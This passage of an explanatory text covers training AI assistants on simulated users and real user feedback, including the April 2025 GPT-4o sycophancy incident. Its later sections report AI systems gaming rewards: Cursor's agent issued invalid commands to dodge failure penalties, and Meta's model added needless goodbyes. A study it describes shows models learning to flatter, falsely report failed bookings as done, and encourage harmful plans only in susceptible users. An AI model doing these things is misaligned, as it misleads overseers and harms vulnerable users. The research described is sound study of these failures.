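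Liang and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. The model refused requests for private information 62% of the time originally, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight feedback. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 originally, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. The changes after immediate feedback were small, so these tests are little evidence that training on shoppers' first impressions damages a model generally. The benefits of hindsight feedback seem to extend beyond shopping, and the models trained on it also did better on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two tests of factual accuracy.

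### Training an assistant against simulated users

The simulated shopper only had to choose from a few options. In most conversations, a user explains, corrects and changes their mind, and the outcome depends on the whole exchange. Ordinary RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because they don't yet contain an answer.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply based on how the conversation goes afterwards. A language model playing the user continues the conversation several times from each possible reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of these continuations. The score combines success at the task with an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Suppose that writing a draft immediately leads to an average score of 0.6. Asking about the intended reader first leads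 to a better document worth 0.9, minus a penalty of 0.1 for the extra exchange. The question's reward is then 0.8, so training favours asking it.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way with GPT-4o-mini as the user. In tests with simulated users, the best version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. They also had 201 crowd workers write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with a model trained without such simulations, and people spent 10.4% less time. Satisfaction is a form of approval, but saving time benefits the user, so this is some evidence that the method helps real people.

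Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tie the reward more closely to the task. They built eight practice environments in which an assistant has to get information from a simulated user, for example to plan a trip or guess what the user is thinking of. In most of them, fixed rules decide whether the assistant has made progress. The best training method gave more credit for early progress, using this total for a conversation:

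R = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first turn, r₂ in the second, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ in item response theory). With γ at 0.8, a point earned in the fourth turn counts 0.51 times as much as one earned in the first. This discourages the assistant from asking more questions than it needs.

Qian and colleagues also let real people play two of the guessing games with the trained models. In one game, the larger model guessed 78% of the items correctly when people played the user and 56% when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o tended to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people gave helpful hints. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), this test had only five participants and a simplified procedure that was vulnerable to data leakage, so it shows little about how well the training works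 for users in general.

### When the simulation is wrong about people

Real users made the guessing game easier, but they can make other tasks much harder. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed customer-service tasks with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading models. These models are trained to be helpful assistants, and when they play users they state their needs clearly and cooperate. With two small models that had no special training to act as users, the agent's success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with real people.

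Phan and colleagues trained a model called MIMESIS specifically to imitate users. It learned from real conversations and from people's own reports of why they had written a message. It also practised 13 kinds of awkward but realistic behaviour, such as gradually changing a request or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user scored 29.5 on average across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. Nine other language models played the users in the tests, so the result shows that the agents can cope with unfamiliar simulated users, but not how much they would help people.

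Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested their assistants with people. They trained copies of one small model in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another had also been trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

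| Comparison | Share of choices for the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the untrained original | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the untrained original | 58.1% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the one trained with the role-playing simulator | 57.3% |

The first assistant's score with its own simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people liked it no better than the original. It had apparently learned to please one unrealistic user. Using a larger model to simulate the user did not clearly help either, probably because a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

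Real messages made the simulation useful, but the user study measured people's preferences, not whether they wrote better texts. In automatic tests, the better assistant gave clearer and more detailed answers, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not improve significantly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the simulated user's own ratings as the reward. This worked better than an external judge on a benchmark of user requests. However, it still trains the assistant on predicted approval, and a simulator that imitates people faithfully may also imitate their misjudgments.

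Predicted outcomes can also be wrong because they depend on what the simulated person does with the answer. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. For naming conditions, simulated patients' success in each scenario was unrelated to real people's.

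Such an error can reverse the choice between two answers. In this invented example, the developer sees only the middle column.

| Medical reply | Simulated patients who act correctly | Real patients who act correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lists every likely condition with its warning signs | 90% | 40% |
| Asks one question, then recommends one action | 80% | 60% |

The simulated patients read the whole list and apply it correctly, so training favours the reply that helps fewer real patients. Hindsight feedback would not correct this, because the judge would see the simulated patients' good outcomes.

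### When the simulation is wrong about outcomes

In the marketplace, the world model had little to predict because the facts that decided the outcome were in a table, which is not the case for most advice. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot's answer doesn't influence those mistakes, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user. But the chatbot can still learn to give advice that works only in the simulation.

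In the loan example, suppose the world model also averages the shop's growth figures and predicts that sales will grow by 6% a year. In its simulated future, the owner repays the loan easily, is satisfied, and prefers the wrong answer. The chatbot and the world model make the same mistake, which is especially likely if both come from the same language model. An ordinary rater might have noticed the error, but one who has just seen the loan repaid has less reason to look for it.

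Developers can check some simulated outcomes against real ones. A shop could compare predicted returns with actual returns within weeks, and a programming assistant could record whether its code was still in use. The outcome of a five-year loan would be known too late to help with training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

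Developers can catch mistaken assumptions about users early by testing an assistant with simulators that weren't used to train it. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator dropped from 88.5 points to 72.9 with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that second simulator scored at least 82 with every simulator. A developer who ran this test would have had warning of the disappointing result with people before paying for a user study. The test works only if at least one of the simulators behaves like the people who will use the assistant, and a developer needs some real users to check that.

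## How users' reactions become training data

Simulated users help only if they behave like real ones, but an assistant already in use has real users. They vote on its answers, correct them, keep the parts they like and rephrase their questions. A developer can record these reactions and train the next model on them. Users then do part of the raters' job, without guidelines or pay and often without knowing it.

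### What a developer can record

User feedback is explicit when users deliberately judge an answer, for example by pressing a thumbs-down. It is implicit when the developer infers a judgment from something users did for another reason.

| Signal | What the developer learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked the answer | Few people vote, and a vote gives no reason |
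| Choice between two answers | Which one the user preferred | Both may be wrong |
| Accepted code suggestion | The user wanted it at that moment | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Edited answer | What the user changed | The change may suit only that user |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed something | The first question may have been unclear |
| Written correction | What the user thinks was wrong | The user may be mistaken |

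Users rarely vote explicitly on responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers voted on about 0.6% of turns. A language model that classified the tone of their messages found satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of turns, and frustration was about seven times as common. In a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. However, Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

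The content of a message can be more useful than its tone, but a developer first has to recognise which messages contain feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations, distinguishing praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, supplying a correction, and asking for missing information. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correctly marked. Newer models probably do better, but any mistakes at this stage carry over into the training data.

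### What the buttons leave out

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined ChatGPT's feedback features and surveyed 526 of its users in May 2023, focusing on people who had given feedback. Users could rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a written comment, or mark a regenerated answer as better than the first, worse or the same. Among respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the first, and 29% had written a comment. By May 2024, ChatGPT also offered preset reasons for a thumbs-down and sometimes asked users to choose between two answers.

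Users could not change a rating after sending it, discuss it with other users or submit one as a group. They also had to rate a particular answer, so someone who thought ChatGPT shouldn't give a certain kind of advice at all had no button for saying so, but could write it in the comment box.

Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common main motive. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a bug or suggest a feature. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design steers people towards comments on performance. But the survey didn't compare designs, and people may simply care most about whether an answer works.

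According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI trained reward models on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, along with other labelled comparisons, and these models helped GPT-4 invent fewer facts than GPT-3.5.

### Turning complaints into preference labels

If a user replies "add some figures", the developer learns both that something was missing and what to change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such messages in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They worked with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% tried again with feedback, 5% tried again without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise.

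The first version of RLHI turns the attempts with feedback into preference labels:

1. A language model reads a user's past conversations and summarises their preferences in a short description, which the researchers call a persona.
2. The model rewrites the answer that the user was unhappy with, using the user's follow-up message as guidance.
3. The rewrite and the original become a preference label, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.
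4. A reward model scores both answers in light of the persona. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and they also apply a general quality filter.
5. They train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

In simplified notation, this training maximises the average of:

log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x, p) / π_ref(y⁺|x, p)) − log(π(y⁻|x, p) / π_ref(y⁻|x, p))])

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ the original answer, x the conversation so far and p the persona. The other symbols have the same meaning as in RLHF. The formula rewards the model for making the rewrite more likely than it was before training, and the original less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the rewrite twice as likely and the original half as likely. The bracket is then 1.39, and σ gives 53%, up from 50% at the start.

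The second version covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model scores them in light of the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference label. No user has judged either answer, so the user influences the label only through the request and the persona.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in both ways. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they had Llama write new answers to fit the surrounding messages. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's original answers rather than the ones in the training data.

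To test the models, OpenAI's o3 compared their answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. It judged which answer each user would prefer overall, taking their earlier conversations into account.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the old answer or the feedback | 46.3% |
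| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

The rewrites guided by feedback raised the score by 19.5 points. About 14 of those points did not depend on the user's reply, so the feedback itself added between five and six. Personas made a similar but smaller difference in the second version.

Ten people also compared the trained models' answers with the original Llama's, and preferred the trained models' answers 73–74% of the time. They were judging other people's conversations, which is hard to do perfectly.

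Without the filters in step 4, the rewrites improved the score by only 2.5 points, compared with more than 20 in the same comparison with them. RLHI therefore still relies heavily on a reward model to separate good feedback from bad, and that model may have the same blind spots as the people whose judgments it learned from.

### Learning from the next message without labels

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model to answer from the start more as it would have answered after reading the user's complaint. This relies on the fact that language models can often correct an answer once they have read the complaint. The method does not use the sorting, the rewriting or the reward model.

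After the user replies, the researchers show the model the same conversation again, this time with the reply added as a hint. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only calculates how likely each token of its old answer would have been with the hint. For the token yᵢ, the training signal is:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation before the answer and o is the user's reply. Aᵢ is positive when the hint makes a token more likely, and training then reinforces that token and suppresses tokens the hint makes less likely.

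In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the comma a 60% chance originally, but only 5% with the complaint in its context. The comma's signal would be −2.5. If the chance of "YES" rose from 90% to 95%, its signal would be only +0.05. Training would make the comma much less likely and hardly change the "YES", whereas a thumbs-down on the whole answer could not separate the two.

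Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which included about 50,000 user replies. WildFeedback is a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried training on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, one of four small models they trained.

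| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest and nearly disappeared with random conversations. Results also varied between models. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and code. When the researchers instead trained this model to imitate the ChatGPT answers in WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them. The main results compare each model with itself before training, so another way of using the same replies might have worked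 better.

The model learns almost nothing from replies that are unrelated to its answer. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email. A mistaken correction is more of a problem. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the shop owner that average growth was 1.8%, and the owner replies that it is obviously 6%. If the model accepts this, the hint makes the correct figure less likely, and training makes the model less likely to give correct figures in similar conversations with other users.

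Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises what the individual user wants, which makes it suitable for personalisation. They tested it with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. After only 50 interactions, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

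### Whether the feedback is too noisy to use

Liu and colleagues are less optimistic about learning from users' replies. For each answer that a user had complained about, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new ones, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. A reward model preferred the answer informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

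Training on these answers gave mixed results. With WildChat data, adding the complaints raised the score of a small model, Vicuna 7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

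Praise can be misleading too. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from people who were comparing models, some users praised a model because it answered a harmful request it should have refused. If a developer simply trained a model to repeat praised answers, the model would also learn from these answers.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback works but the evaluation fails to show the benefit. They planted errors, such as reversed cause and effect, in good answers to 500 difficult prompts and wrote simulated feedback on the errors. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without the feedback.

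An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Answers and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
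| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in all four settings, but the judge often failed to choose the corrected answer. The judge did worst on the larger model's revisions, probably because problems that a strong model can't fix alone are also hard for another strong model to detect. The revisions without feedback more often improved the style, which seems to have influenced the judge. Ties count as failures in the last column, so where it shows 34%, the judge didn't necessarily choose the uncorrected answer in the other 66% of cases.

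The results for planted errors are convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions about which errors had been fixed, their agreement with it was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the real complaints it was only 0.24. The 89% and 70% are therefore rough estimates, as is the 34%, which depends on the same decisions. The test also favours feedback somewhat, because it measures whether a revision did what the user asked, and only one of the two models was given that request.

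In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answers informed by feedback may well have won only 19% of the time because the judge couldn't see the complaint. That doesn't explain the 48%, because the reward model did see the complaint in that comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only revised answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training a model, but they didn't test this. The evidence so far suggests that a complaint is a good guide to repairing the answer it's about, but it's less certain to help a model answer other people.

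Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback in a smaller test with planted errors. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of answers without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong (much like a thumbs-down), 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when also told how to fix it.

### Corrections that apply to everyone

Some feedback helps a model answer the user who gave it but is weak evidence of what other people want. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. The revised recipe is better for this user, but a model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people. The researchers had a language model pick out the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected only 47.9% of the complaints. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed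 with 86% of them.

More than half of the complaints could therefore train a general model to respond worse. This may partly explain why unfiltered feedback did so little in RLHI. It also suggests another way to interpret Liu and colleagues' 19%, since an answer that meets one user's unstated wish can be worse for the original request.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds this distinction into training. The system splits each user's reply into separate points. Points that a fully valid answer to the original request must include, such as a factual correction, are fixes, and the model learns them as default behaviour. Other points, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, are optional refinements. A second component learns when such refinements are appropriate and adds them only then. The system learns nothing from unrelated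 requests, such as one for a poem.

This sorting does not show whether the user is right. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) therefore recommends that developers trust a user's judgment only when the user can check the result, skip unclear reactions instead of guessing, and add verified outcomes where they exist. Under the first rule, a programmer's report that the code crashes would count, but the shop owner's satisfaction with a growth rate would not.

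### What coding assistants have gained

Coding tools suit this kind of training because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

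0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's average reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is -0.15. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects data and trains again, with 1.5 to 2 hours between steps.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 out of 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. This probably makes the tool less distracting, but the figures don't show whether programmers finished their work sooner.

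GitHub found that how often programmers accept suggestions was a poor target on its own for its assistant, Copilot, because a heavy focus on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. The company now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. A newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but it also had new training data and responded faster, so the choice of target can't account for all of the improvement.

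In March 2026, Cursor extended its approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In a test with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and the agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

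The way a company records users' reactions can create loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its agent, Composer, issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

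### Who is heard

When few people vote, the result depends heavily on who they are. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same answer, which satisfies 900 of them and annoys 100. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the annoyed ones vote, the developer gets nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, even though 90% of users were satisfied.

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT daily were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people with experience of other AI tools were somewhat more likely to write comments. Among respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. The survey did not represent all ChatGPT users.

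Votes are also unevenly spread across topics. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a warm goodbye. A developer would learn very little from them about how well the chatbot explains a tax rule.

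Users' standards can rise while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks votes on pairs of unchanged models. For English prompts, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, and it also rose in every other language with enough votes. A developer who compares this year's ratings with last year's could mistake higher expectations for a worse model.

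Some votes are hostile, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few users' votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method also can't tell hostile feedback from benign, so a developer needs separate safeguards before training on what users send.

### Consent and default settings

A person who presses a thumbs-down means to send the developer a message, but someone who rephrases a question is only trying to get an answer and may not know that a model could learn from it. Any consent to training on the rephrased question has to come from terms or settings that the person accepted earlier.

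The people whose conversations make up WildChat agreed to share them in exchange for free access to GPT models. RLHI and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method both rely on this dataset. The exchange was clearer than a default setting that users may never notice, but people who accept it may ask about different things from people who would rather pay for privacy.

Default settings largely determine how many people take part. Suppose one user in ten changes the setting. A developer that includes everyone by default can train on conversations from 90% of users, while one that asks first can train on conversations from only 10%. The larger group is probably more representative, but many of its members never made a choice. Everyone in the smaller group chose to take part, but they may be mostly enthusiasts.

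Rules for different kinds of account can also skew the data. If a developer excludes business customers, as OpenAI does by default for human review of conversations, the model learns less from people at work. Opting out later can keep a user's new conversations out of the data, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the old ones.

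## What happens when user approval becomes the reward

Developers can learn what people like from users' votes, and people often like hearing that they are right. A model trained on those votes may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with, flatters or validates people even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI released such a model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

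### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, each combining many small training changes that staff had tested separately. The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

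One of the April changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A new reward can do this even if the primary reward scores flattery as low as before. In this invented example, the primary reward puts a flattering answer 0.5 points below a balanced one, while the user-feedback reward puts it 0.8 points above. With w as the weight of user feedback, the flattering answer's total advantage is:

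0.8 · w − 0.5 · (1 − w)

The last column assumes that the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often and that training reaches the optimum at β = 0.1.

| Weight of user feedback | Flattering answer's advantage | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | 25% |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | 82% |

The change is gradual in the weights but abrupt in the model's behaviour. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

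The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's checks before launch had given little warning of this. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some of them were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

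The A/B test measured votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Because the new reward also came from votes, a model that had learned to win votes would do well in the test whether or not its advice was good. The testers based their doubts on a different kind of evidence, which was a reason to give those doubts more weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

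Retellings often make the size of the votes' contribution seem more certain than it is. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison between models trained with and without the new reward. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, but describes votes as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. So OpenAI had probably used votes in some form before without the same result.

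### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy as part of its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and flaws in personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously and might invite some users to try models before launch. In its first statement, it promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback and to let them choose between several default personalities.

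GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In its system card, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's advances. In preliminary results from early A/B tests, sycophancy in GPT-5's main model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to the benchmark site Wizwand's page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. A lot of flattery can still remain after such a fall. If 20% of answers were sycophantic before a 69% fall, about 6% would be afterward.

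Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, describes a swift backlash from some users when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Critics found GPT-5 stiff and robotic, and GPT-4o more human. A developer that reduces flattery may therefore lose approval even if the answers improve, though it's unclear from the complaints whether people missed the flattery itself or just a friendlier style.

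In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also created new tests for the update, including one for emotional reliance, graded by language models. Project Lily's rules against flattery are another safeguard. These measures cover how the models behave and how the company checks them, so they don't show how much users' votes now count in training.

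### What Meta gained by training on hearts

Meta's experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect because the company trained three versions of one model that differed only in how much user approval counted. Han and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's message would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers increased the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the million training examples.

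They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. If hearts made up ten percentage points more of a person's first-day reactions, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and also stay longer, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone stay. The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests.

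The researchers then trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They changed only the weight on hearts between versions and tested each one with real users on at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
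| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Among the most common uses, the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The messages became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first.

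Helpfulness and safety both fell in the paper's detailed results, although its introduction describes them as maintained. Helpfulness here is the score from another reward model, which Meta trained on annotators' choices. The 16% drop therefore means that users gave hearts to different kinds of answers from those annotators preferred. It doesn't directly show that users got worse help. Other results are still concerning, because the hearts reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

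The 9.7% gain is also less certain than the larger one. Its p-value of 0.034 assumes that the prompts are independent, although one person may have sent many of them. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for answers that score well on helpfulness, which would give a model little reward for adding a pointless goodbye.

### How a model can learn to single out susceptible users

Meta's model said goodbye too often to everyone, which is easy to notice, but a model could also behave badly only towards people who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with simulated users in four settings. Users discussed a harmful temptation with a chatbot as they might with a therapist, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked political questions, or wanted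 to book a ticket when the booking tool didn't work.

Language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the process. They had set up these users to reward certain bad behaviour, and the model learned this behaviour within a few rounds despite its safety training. It encouraged users' harmful plans, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

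Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible. Each user had a short background, and the susceptible users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share the paper reports, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave sensible advice to the rest. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

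An invented example shows why this increases the reward. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Balanced advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone balanced advice | 784 | 4 | 788 |
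| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Approval rises from 78.8% to 80.2%, which a developer would probably welcome as a small improvement. Someone who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

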